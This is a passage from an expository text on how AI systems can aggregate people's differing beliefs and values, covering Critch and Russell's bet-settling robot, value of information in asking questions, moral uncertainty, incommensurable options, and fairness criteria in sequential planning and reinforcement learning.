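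Recent work shows how fragile this solution is. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people find some distributions more plausible than others. Each person i has a penalty cᵢ(p), which is 0 for the distributions they find most plausible and higher for the rest. They judge option f at least as good as option g if, for every distribution p,

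Eₚ(f) + cᵢ(p) ≥ Eₚ(g)

where Eₚ is expected utility under p. A large penalty therefore makes an implausible distribution less likely to block the judgement. If tastes are diverse enough, the Pareto principle requires society's penalty to satisfy c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p), where aᵢ is person i's weight. Society must find at least one distribution most plausible, with a penalty of 0, and everyone who has a positive weight must then give that distribution a penalty of 0 as well. If one group considers 1% the single most plausible figure and another considers it to be 1.1%, society has to ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise.

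Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, look at people who withhold judgement. They consider the principle that society shouldn't judge X at least as good as Y if nobody in it does. In their example, two politicians both put the chance of an event between 20% and 80%. A reform gives the first politician a utility of 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the second the reverse. The status quo gives both 0.

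The reform's expected utility runs from −50 to 10 for each politician. Neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good, so under the principle society may not do so either. But the two politicians' utilities from the reform add up to −40 whatever happens. The first politician hesitates because the event may be likely and the second because it may be unlikely, so their unanimity is spurious even though their beliefs are identical. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are diverse enough, the principle lets society take account of more than one person's tastes only if all those people share a single probability distribution.

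The principle becomes workable if society applies it only to choices on which people's tastes agree. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile if the event's probability is at least 70%. One politician puts that probability between 60% and 80%, and the other between 20% and 30%, so neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. An earlier rule from Danan and colleagues would let society adopt 80% as its only estimate and approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's condition prevents this by requiring society's range to include a figure between 30% and 60%. More generally, society can't discard a distribution that everybody finds plausible.

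### A machine that settles bets

Another solution is to keep the full Pareto principle and let people's weights depend on which state occurs. Mongin and Pivato prove a theorem of this kind, in which the people who gave the highest probability to the state that occurs get the most weight. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, found the same pattern for a machine that acts for several principals over time.

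In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. The robot could always split the cake, which gives each of them 20. It could also give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

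A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow it. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, sharing it scores 20, and giving him the whole cake scores 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. The robot always shares if r is between ⅓ and ⅔. Outside that range, one of them never gets any cake. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔, two options tie, and however the robot breaks the tie, one of them has an expected utility of at most 20.

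Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy gives one principal more without giving another less, where each principal's expected utility depends on that principal's own beliefs. They prove that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it responds to any observations o with the action that maximizes

w₁P₁(o)E₁(U₁ | o) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(U₂ | o)

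Here P₁(o) is the probability the first principal originally assigned to the observations, given the machine's past actions. E₁(U₁ | o) is the utility this principal expects from the action after learning o. The proof starts from the fact that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' initial expected utilities. Each expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by that principal's probabilities. When the machine later chooses its response to one observation, the sum therefore still multiplies each principal's expected utility by the probability that principal originally assigned to that observation.

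With equal starting weights, the robot updates them as follows when it sees a red cake:

| | Starting weight | Probability given to red | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the weights reverse and Bob gets the whole cake. If the two had agreed on the probabilities, every observation would have multiplied both weights by the same number, and the robot would have kept Harsanyi's fixed weights.

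The calculation is the same as in Bayes's rule, but the weights measure how much each person's interests count rather than how likely their theory is to be true. If upstream and downstream households started with equal weights and never revised their estimates, then after 100 storms without a breach, an upstream household's interests would count about 138 times as much as a downstream household's.

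### Should the robot take the bet?

An observer who thinks red and green equally likely values the bet at 15 for each person, less than the 20 each gets from sharing. The bet is worse in total whatever the chance of red. If that chance is p, Alice expects 30p and Bob 30(1 − p), which always add up to 30, while sharing gives them 40. The bet also fails the No-Betting test, because Alice gains only if p is above ⅔ and Bob only if it is below ⅓, so no single probability makes both better off. A planner who averaged their beliefs would put the chance of red at 50% and split the cake. The policy that is optimal by Critch and Russell's standard therefore depends on the kind of agreement that Mongin rejects.

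There is a good case for letting Alice and Bob have their bet anyway. Critch and Russell assume that each knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their mind. Unlike the two people with the playing card, they have no hidden evidence to combine. They are risking only their own cake, and both would want to reprogram a robot that split the cake instead.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) focuses on whether people will agree to share a machine at all. Its examples are a couple buying a household robot and two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. If the nations can't agree on the system's policy, they may race to build separate ones and have less time to make either one safe. The benefit of avoiding such a race could far exceed the loss from an inefficient bet. But this supports the bet only if the parties would refuse to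 share without it, since an agreement without the bet may also be better for both than a race.

The bet also works only if the loser keeps to the agreement. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob knows he will get nothing and has a strong incentive to switch it off. Critch and Russell acknowledge the same problem with contracts. A contract that settles such bets may make negotiation easier, but only if the parties uphold it afterwards.

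It is also unclear whether good predictors deserve more weight. Mongin and Pivato suggest that they do if they prepared better, and that people might endorse this weighting for themselves, since each would have the most influence in the situations they thought most likely. But poor predictors have probably prepared less well, which could be a reason to compensate them. Mongin and Pivato also mention the view that the accuracy or luck of people's beliefs shouldn't decide questions of social ethics. For Hayashi and Lombardi, the answer depends on how far people are responsible for their own beliefs. On this view, someone who ignored a clear flood warning has a weaker claim than someone who never received one.

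Critch and Russell's theorem therefore suits a few principals who negotiate over their own property and understand what they are agreeing to. Most households near a dam, by contrast, have never negotiated with one another and don't know each other's estimates, and some have much better access to flood data than others. The dam's operator would do better to pool the evidence, publish a single estimate and keep every household's weight the same whether or not the dam breaks.

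## When it is unclear what people value

Better flood data can show how likely a dam is to fail, but not how much a home matters compared with a fishery. That comparison can be unclear for several reasons. The AI system may lack information about what people prefer, which it could get by asking them. Its designers may be unsure which moral view is right, and asking more people wouldn't settle that. Or the values may not fit on one scale, so even someone who knew every relevant fact couldn't rank the options.

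### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an assistant has to book one of two flights and is 80% sure that its user prefers the cheaper one. The preferred flight has a utility of 10 and the other has 0. Booking the cheaper flight without asking has an expected utility of 8, while asking first guarantees 10, so the answer is worth 2. The assistant should ask if the interruption lowers the user's utility by less than that. If the other flight had a utility of 9, the answer would be worth only 0.2. An assistant that followed a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would ask in both cases.

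Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a procedure for language models. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = P(y₁)V(y₁) + … + P(yₖ)V(yₖ) − V

where y₁ to yₖ are the possible answers, V is the expected utility of the best action now, and V(y) is the expected utility of the best action after answer y. The model estimates the probabilities itself and asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. It acts once no question is worth its cost. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the procedure did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

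Asking a person a question can delay other work that needs their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that keeps searching for the answer itself uses its own time but leaves the person free to help with other tasks. Similarly, when an engineer supervises ten gates during a storm, answering a question about one gate may delay an answer about another.

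### Whom the questions help

A program that asks only when the average user gains can neglect people with unusual tastes. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this in a simple model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences, for example about activities on a trip, and belongs to one of two groups. Members of one group start with "no" to everything and members of the other with "yes", and each preference then flips with probability p. The program knows the size of the groups and p, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

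U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses, so a question costs as much as a wrong guess.

With ten preferences, a 10% chance of a flip and equally large groups, guessing everything gives an expected utility of 5. Asking one question raises this to about 7.4, because the answer usually reveals the user's group, but asking a second lowers it to about 6.6. If 90% of users belong to one group, guessing everything gives 8.2 and asking one question gives about 7.4, so the program should ask nothing. Users in the majority then get 9 on average, while users in the minority get 1.

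Park and colleagues next give extra weight to users who end up badly off. A parameter γ sets the aversion to inequality, where 0 gives the utilitarian rule, 1 gives Nash welfare, and larger values approach maximin. The program now hedges by mixing guesses that suit each group. If p is small, the best number of questions first rises with γ, then falls, eventually to zero. Questions cannot improve the worst possible result, because a user for whom every guess is wrong has a utility of 0 however many questions the program asks. Asking questions also leaves fewer guesses, which makes it more likely that all of them are wrong.

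The fall to zero did not appear in real data. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as liked, and treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was 4 for γ = 0, 9 for γ = 5 and 10 for γ = 10. With that weighting, asking about everything guarantees each person a utility of 7, so the worst-off gain from questions. The fall to zero therefore depends on how burdensome questions are, which a designer concerned about minorities should measure first.

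The sushi data also show a weakness in judging questions one at a time. Under the utilitarian rule, the benefit of asking one or two questions was too small to justify asking them, but the benefit of asking three was large enough. Dong and colleagues' procedure evaluates only the next question, so it could have stopped before asking any.

### Acting on a disputed moral view

Suppose the chance of a breach is 2.5%, so keeping the flood gates shut loses 25 homes on average. Opening them destroys 15 homes on high ground that a breach would not reach. Under one moral view, what matters is the number of homes lost, so opening the gates scores +10. Under another, it is forbidden to destroy the homes of people who were never in danger, so opening them scores −20. Keeping them shut scores 0 under both views. The designers have a credence, or degree of belief, of 60% in the first view and 40% in the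 second.

The simplest rule is to follow the most probable view, so the program opens the gates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out the main alternative, which is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given view. Opening scores

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2

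which is less than 0, so the program keeps the gates shut.

Following the most probable view means ignoring even a 49% chance that an act is an atrocity. The result also depends on how designers count views. If the 60% were divided equally among three slightly different ways of counting homes, the 40% view would become the most probable one and the program would hold. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this, because all three versions favour opening. But that rule can rank A over B, B over C and C over A. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended following the most probable view, gave it up in 2022. Following the most probable view can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every view the person takes seriously.

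A different problem for expected choiceworthiness is that the −20 has no natural unit. Halving all the second view's figures changes none of its rankings, even of gambles, but opening the gates then scores 6 − 4 = +2, so the program opens them. Comparing welfare between people raises a similar difficulty. Some views share a value that can fix the scale. If one view counts only welfare and another counts welfare and beauty, it is natural to let a unit of welfare matter equally under both. A view that counts homes and a view that prohibits a kind of act share no obvious value of this kind.

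Another approach rescales the views to give each equal influence before weighting them by credence. Ted Lockhart proposed equalizing the gap between the best and worst available options under each view. With only two options, this always favours the more probable view, however grave the wrong is under the other view. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead equalize the variance of each view's scores across all possible options. This lets the stakes matter again, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each of infinitely many options.

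Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral uncertainty should affect what a person does. They think people ought to follow the true moral principles, whatever they believe. This view is little help to designers, because they can only act on their beliefs about which principles are true.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credence in a moral theory should vary with the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The robot cannot predict well how long the blockade will last, so they would give utilitarianism less credence when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not the patient.

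Using different credences for different acts can override a unanimous ranking. Suppose one moral view gives A 10 and B 9, and another gives A 2 and B 1. If the credences in the two views are 20% and 80% when scoring A, but 50% each when scoring B, then A scores 3.6 and B scores 5, so B wins even though both views rank A higher. Szabo and Modgil accept this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. It looks more like a reason to keep uncertainty about facts separate from uncertainty about moral views. A poor forecast of the blockade is a matter of uncertainty about facts, which the robot can represent with probabilities without lowering its credence in utilitarianism.

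### Votes and bargains between views

Voting methods avoid the need for a common scale by giving each view influence in proportion to its credence. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes one version, the moral parliament, in which an AI would simulate delegates for each view, for example 40% utilitarians, 30% Kantians and 30% virtue ethicists.

The first experiments with such methods in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, come from Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They trained programs on small grid versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the program diverts it onto two others or pushes a large man in front of it:

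| View | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Rule-based | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting represents each view with a separate learning agent. Each agent has a fixed budget of votes, which the program multiplies by the view's credence. In a single choice, each agent learns to spend all its votes on its favourite action, even if it has little at stake. The more probable view therefore always wins, and the program never diverts the trolley, although that is the natural compromise. In a simpler version with two trolleys in a row, the agents learned to save votes for the second when little was at stake in the first.

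Variance voting replaces these tactical votes with each view's own figures, rescaled to have the same variance. It diverts the trolley when the credences are close, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change its decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, scored −300 by the utilitarian view and −10 by the rule-based one, to a case with one person on the side track. Suppose there are five people on the main track, and the program rescales using only the options in this choice. Without doomsday, the utilitarian preference for diverting and the rule-based preference for doing nothing are equally strong. With it, the rule-based preference is about eight times as strong, because the −300 greatly increases the utilitarian variance, so rescaling shrinks the utilitarian difference between the other two options.

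Bargaining can find the compromise without a common scale. One rule, based on Nash welfare, measures each option's gain over the worst option under each view, then picks the option with the largest product of gains. If X is 10, the gains for the three options in the table are 9, 8 and 0 under the utilitarian view and 0, 3 and 4 under the rule-based view. The products are 0, 24 and 0, so the program diverts the trolley. Raising each gain to the power of the view's credence gives more probable views more influence. But an option that is worst under any view still scores 0, so a view with a credence of 1% could rule out an option favored by views with the other 99% of the credence.

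Later work has moved to language models. *MoralReason* (2025) used 680 ambiguous scenarios to train models to apply one chosen framework, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, to new cases. This training makes a single framework easier to apply but does not combine several. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to list everyone involved, imagine their negotiation and treat the result as the moral answer. The model supplies every side of that negotiation, so the result is at best a guess about what real people would accept.

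*MET* (2026) has a model choose how to handle moral uncertainty in each situation, from a list of rules that includes following the most probable answer, maximizing expected value and maximin. This gives the model a lot of discretion. At the dam, it would open the gates if it followed the most probable answer and keep them shut if it maximized expected value, so it would decide the outcome by choosing the rule. Designers should fix the rule in advance, even though they may be as unsure about rules as about moral views.

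### Values without a common scale

A student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying with his mother. He found neither option better, but they were not equally good either. If they had been, a slightly more useful role in the fight would have settled the choice, and it would not have. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognize incommensurable options.

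An optimiser that adds up weighted objectives gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. The other common method lists the Pareto-optimal options, those that no alternative beats in one respect without doing worse in another. That list can contain both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, so choosing between two options on it is not necessarily hard. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, and left the choice among the Pareto-optimal ones to policymakers.

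Wang thinks this matters because many human values have no exact exchange rate between them that engineers could program in. Data on people's choices are also misleading. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it after reflection, and the data don't show which. Wang adds that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, but concedes that nobody has demanded that older software find choices hard.

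A possible remedy is to give the agent several reasonable sets of weights and have it prefer an option only if that option scores higher under every set. Suppose the gates at Hvide Sande can follow schedule A, which scores 10 for fish and 4 for boats, or schedule B, which scores 6 and 8. With 60% of the weight on fish and 40% on boats, A scores 7.6 and B 6.8. With those weights reversed, A scores 6.4 and B 7.2, so the agent prefers neither schedule. A small improvement to A would break a tie, but here the agent would still have no preference if A's score for fish rose to 10.5. The method resembles the permissive rules for ambiguous probabilities, though Wang does not assume that one set of weights is correct but unknown.

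According to Wang, an agent that recognizes a hard choice can resolve it only by revising its own objectives to form a preference. No known system can do this as people do, and it is unclear whether anyone should build one that can. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, would leave such choices to politics. They distinguish norms that a program could learn from cases where no agreed standard exists yet. In those cases, the people affected have to work out a standard, and developers need ways to hear their dissent.

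Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar position from theorems about populations of different sizes. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four plausible conditions:

- Some population Q of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
- Making everyone in Q happier and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse. Call the result R.
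- If the added group is large enough, an equal population L of the same size as R is at least as good as R, even if its welfare is only slightly above that of the added people.
- Making everyone in L equally better off makes things better.

If the added lives are barely worth living, the improved version of L can still consist of such lives. This improved L is better than L, which is at least as good as R, which is at least as good as Q. But by the first condition, Q is at least as good as the improved L, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

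Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use a complete ranking. One alternative is to leave some comparisons undecided. At least two comparisons in the circle must then be undecided, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Another is to assign probabilities to rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n conditions in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more, which is 25% for four conditions. A program could choose the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise request supervision.

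But a program has to act anyway. The gates are always either open or shut, and doing nothing leaves them as they are. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, and by that standard a program that always opens the gates ranks opening above holding, even if its designers say the values are incommensurable. A program that chooses freely each time can end up worse off than it began. If B is incommensurable with both A and a slightly better version of A, the program could swap the better version for B and later swap B for A. To prevent this, it needs a fixed rule or a record of its past choices. Eckersley admits that deciding how to act is the largest difficulty with incomplete rankings.

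Wang answers that picking an option is different from preferring it. If a program tosses a coin and opens the gates, that does not show that opening was better, or that the program should do the same next time. This is true, but it does not help a program that must act within seconds. Its designers have in effect chosen a rule for the hard cases, and they should publish it. When there is more time, an operator could use simulations to find the storms in which reasonable weights favor different choices. The operator could then ask residents, before the flood season, whether the gates should open in those storms.

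## Computing policies for decisions that unfold over time

Even when the values and probabilities are agreed, a program may have to make a series of linked decisions. Releasing water from a dam tonight, for example, changes the danger to the dam tomorrow.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward or cost for each step, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions, so the current state has to include everything relevant, such as the water level and the latest forecast.

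Suppose a storm lasts two nights, and the water behind the dam is at a normal level on the first evening. The program can wait, or it can release some water, which destroys two homes downstream. The chance that the water will be dangerously high on the second evening is 50% if the program waits and 10% if it releases water. If the level is normal that evening, no more homes are lost. If it is high, the program must either keep the gates shut, which loses 10 homes on average, or open them, which loses 15.

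Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards:

1. On the second evening, the expected loss is 0 at a normal level. At a high level, the program keeps the gates shut, with an expected loss of 10.
2. On the first evening, waiting has an expected loss of 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and releasing water has an expected loss of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.

The program should therefore release water. If it considered only the first night, it would wait, because waiting costs nothing that night.

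Many systems run indefinitely, so there is no last night to start from. Planners then usually multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step into the future. The value v(s) of being in state s under the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and r is the immediate reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes several ways to solve this equation. Value iteration starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so removing 99% of it takes at most 44 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 459 if γ is 0.99. Policy iteration calculates the value of a complete policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one,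 and repeats until no switch helps.

In an ordinary MDP of this kind, at least one optimal policy does not depend on the past and never randomizes. Both properties are useful in practice, because a policy that depends on the whole history is hard to store, and a doctor would struggle to explain a treatment chosen at random. Planners who care about fairness, ambiguity or risk often have to give up one or both of these properties.

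### Four orders of combining

Unless social cost is a plain sum, the order in which a planner combines costs over time, over chance and over people affects which policy is best. Adding over time and averaging over chance always give the same result in either order, so the best policy depends only on whether the planner applies the social cost function before or after each of these steps.

Hall and colleagues distinguish four criteria, named using S for the sum over time, C for the social cost function and E for the expected value. Each name lists the operations from last to first. Jₜ is the list of everyone's costs at time t.

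| Criterion | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | Σₜ C(E[Jₜ]) | Social cost of people's expected costs at each stage, added up |
| SEC | Σₜ E[C(Jₜ)] | Expected social cost at each stage, added up |
| CES | C(E[Σₜ Jₜ]) | Social cost of people's expected totals |
| ECS | E[C(Σₜ Jₜ)] | Expected social cost of people's actual totals |

SCE and CES are ex ante, while SEC and ECS are ex post. A good day can make up for a bad one under CES and ECS, but not under SCE and SEC.

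Hall and colleagues compare the criteria on a task that two people, say Ann and Bob, must get done today and again tomorrow. A program can assign the task to one of them, at a cost of 10 to that person and nothing to the other, or split it, at a cost of 8 to each. Social cost is the larger of their two costs.

| Plan | SCE | SEC | CES | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both days | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
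| Take turns | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each day | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss once for who goes first, then take turns | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Under SCE, a coin toss each day scores 10 because both people expect a cost of 5 each day. Taking turns without a toss scores 20, although it guarantees that neither person bears more than 10 in total. Under ECS, the daily toss scores 15 because half the time the same person gets the task twice and bears 20. Only the single-toss plan scores best, or ties for best, under three of the four criteria.

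SEC is the exception. It splits the task on both days, which leaves Ann and Bob both worse off than taking turns would, with a cost of 16 each instead of 10. That can be right if a good day cannot make up for a bad one, as with drinking water, or if different people are present each day. SEC is also easier to defend on any given evening. Hall and colleagues imagine a resident asking why their lights are out while their neighbour's are on, and a promise of extra power next week may not satisfy that resident.

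### What the program has to remember

The criteria also differ in how hard they are to compute. SEC is the easiest because the program can calculate the social cost of every action in every state beforehand. In the example, the social cost is 10 for assigning the task and 8 for splitting it. Once these social costs are known, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

For SCE and CES, the program can no longer calculate backward one state at a time, because the best action in one state depends on what it would do in others that may never occur. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely. Giving Ann the task when it rains is fair if Bob gets it when it is dry, but unfair if Ann gets it then too. The program therefore has to choose actions for all states together.

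To do this, it optimizes over visit frequencies. The frequency σₜ(x, u) is the probability that at time t the system is in state x and the program takes action u. The frequencies can't be negative, and the total for each state must equal the probability of arriving there from the states before it. Each person's expected cost is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by a known cost. To minimize the largest expected cost, the program chooses frequencies that minimize a number z, which must be at least as large as each person's expected cost. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

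For a single day of the task, ignoring splitting, let q be the frequency with which Ann gets it. Then z must be at least 10q and at least 10(1 − q), so the smallest possible z is 5, with q = ½. In the resulting policy, the probability of taking an action in a state is the frequency of that action divided by the total for the state. The policy needs no record of the past, but it often has to randomize, as it does here. Maximizing Nash welfare is a slightly harder problem, but standard software can solve it too.

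For ECS, the program has to add each person's accumulated cost to the state, because visit frequencies show how often Ann and Bob each get the task but not whether the same person gets it twice. If Ann did the task today, tomorrow's record is (10, 0). Giving Bob the task then leaves the larger total at 10, while giving it to Ann again raises it to 20. With this record in the state, ordinary dynamic programming works again.

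The drawback is the size of the record. If it tracks whether a flood has already damaged each of 20 households, it can take more than a million forms, and the program needs an action for each. The planner also has to decide how far back the record should go. Hall and colleagues suggest discounting old costs or dropping them after a while, since a society may not want an allocation from ten years ago to affect today's.

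### Spare buses

Hall and colleagues tested the four criteria in a simulated bus network. An operator runs six buses in a city and three in a suburb, and has four spares to allocate each day for a week. City demand switches at random between moderate and high, and buses sometimes need a day of maintenance. At the start, the average wait is 5 minutes in the city and 10 in the suburb. One extra bus would shorten the wait by about 0.7 minutes in the city and 2.5 in the suburb, but the city has many more passengers.

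A zone's utility is the waiting time that the spare buses save all its passengers together. Under the utilitarian rule, the four criteria give the same result, and most spares go to the city. The researchers then used maximin, which protects whichever zone gains less:

- SEC equalized the zones' gains every day, which meant sending more buses to the suburb exactly when city demand was high. Over the week, both zones ended up with less than under the other criteria.
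- SCE and CES sent more buses to the city on busy days and made it up to the suburb on quieter ones. The zones came out nearly equal in a typical week, with high demand on about a quarter of the days, but far apart in a week when demand was high every day.
- ECS kept track of what each zone had already received, and left much smaller gaps at the end of both weeks.

A policy that is fair on average can still be unfair in a particular week, as it was in the week of constant high demand. The program relied on quiet days, but there were none, and it could not correct for this because it had no record of past allocations. However, the simulation is small, and its measure of utility is questionable. Equal gains for the zones mean that each city passenger saves less time than each suburban one, because the city has more passengers.

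### When compensation never arrives

Energy systems often use model predictive control. At each step, the program plans several hours ahead, carries out only the first action, measures the results and plans again. Replanning lets the program react to surprises, but it can also undo a fair plan.

Suppose a program plans two days ahead and assigns a daily task to Ann today and Bob tomorrow. The next day it makes a new two-day plan, ignoring who has already done the task. Both orders are equally good, so if the program always breaks the tie the same way, it assigns Ann first again. Ann ends up doing the task every day, even though each plan divides the work fairly.

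Hall and colleagues found a related problem in a simulation of households with batteries on a shared grid. Each household's outcome depended on what it paid for energy and on how inconvenient its hours of use were. One maximin plan gave a household no energy from the grid in the first few hours and compensated it later. They warn that if the program keeps replanning, it may never carry out the later part of the plan, and the household may get nothing.

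They then reduced the capacity of a line serving three of the households for six hours. The maximin and Nash plans would have spread the extra cost over everyone on the grid, while the utilitarian plan would have left nearly all of it with the three households. But when the program replanned at every step, maximin, which is meant to protect the worst-off household, put an even larger burden on the worst-affected household than the utilitarian rule did. It also raised the total cost by 13%, compared with 4% for Nash.

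If the program carried Ann's past costs into each new plan, her share could not keep growing. For realistic systems, though, Hall and colleagues know of no general guarantee for plans that compensate people over time. The usual proofs require an objective that adds up separate scores for each step, and applying the social cost function at every step meets this requirement. If each plan must also end at the best steady state, the long-run average social cost will be no higher than at that steady state. But this approach rules out compensating one person's bad hour with a good one later. An operator who wants compensation should therefore test the program with replanning switched on and check what each household has actually received.

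### Learning fair policies

All these methods require known probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reinforcement learning program instead learns from experience which actions lead to high rewards. Standard methods use the Bellman equation to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state, so they have the same difficulty when fairness depends on the past.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the generalized Gini welfare function, which gives the largest weight to the worst-off person, the next largest to the second worst-off, and so on. Suppose the weights for two people are ⅔ and ⅓, and the last action can give one more unit to either of them. If they have received 10 and 2 so far, giving the unit to the second person makes welfare ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 10 = 5.33, while giving it to the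 first makes it ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 11 = 5. If they have received 2 and 10 instead, it is better to give the unit to the first person, although the state is otherwise the same.

Their method starts from a policy that has already learned to maximize total reward, and leaves it unchanged. A second network learns to score how each action affects welfare, given what everyone has received so far. The program then adjusts the original policy's probabilities:

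new probability of a ∝ π(a | s) × exp(Q(s, R, a)/β)

Here π is the original policy, R is the record of past rewards, Q is the fairness score, and a smaller β gives fairness more influence. An operator could use this to meet a new fairness rule without retraining the whole system.

The first test involved two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. Policies that maximized the total population favoured the dominant species. The adjusted policies left the rarer species with more animals than any other method did, including training policies for fairness from the start. Their total population was still competitive with those of the other methods.

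A second test, in which a program harvests several kinds of crop that regrow, went much less well. These are the results for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm:

| Policy | Total reward | Least-harvested crop | Most-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for total reward | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same policy, adjusted for fairness | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained for fairness from the start | 483 | 52 | 203 |

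The adjustment raised the total but did almost nothing for the least-harvested crop. The original policy gathered almost entirely one crop, so the second network probably had little experience of harvesting the others. Training for fairness from the start worked much better here, but with two other algorithms it also left the least-harvested crop near zero. The test used only five training runs for each method. The adjustment seems useful for policies that already serve everyone to some extent, but unreliable for those that neglect someone almost completely.

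### Expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns

Siddique and colleagues also argue that such programs should maximize the welfare of people's expected returns, which corresponds to CES. They criticize a 2022 method by Fan and colleagues for maximizing expected welfare, which corresponds to ECS, and say that this cannot guarantee fairness.

Maximizing the welfare of expected returns and maximizing expected welfare can lead to different choices. Suppose a program uses the same weights to choose between a sure reward of 4 for each of two people and a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. The toss gives each person an expected reward of 5, so the welfare of expected returns is 5, and a program that maximizes it should toss. But whoever wins, welfare after the toss is ⅓ × 10 ≈ 3.33, so a program that maximizes expected welfare should choose the sure reward, which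 gives 4.

This is a disagreement about ex ante and ex post fairness, and mathematics alone doesn't settle it. The paper's own method is also on the other side of the dispute. One of its theorems shows that, once the state includes past rewards, solving the new problem maximizes expected welfare, but the researchers judged the resulting policies by applying the welfare function to average returns. The mismatch may do little harm in the tests, because expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of expected returns, so raising the first also raises a lower bound on the second. But a designer who wants to give people equal chances could end up with a program that avoids lotteries.

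Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network for many different sets of weights, so users can choose the weights afterwards. They also argue that both memory and randomization make policies fairer. When the goal is the welfare of expected returns, one can replace the other. For example, Ann and Bob can each expect a total cost of 10 either by taking turns, which requires remembering whose turn it is, or by tossing a coin each day, which requires no memory. As Grand-Clément explains, policies without memory can produce every possible combination of visit frequencies if they can randomize, and expected returns depend only on those frequencies. Memory therefore adds nothing to this kind of fairness once policies can randomize, though it remains essential for ECS.

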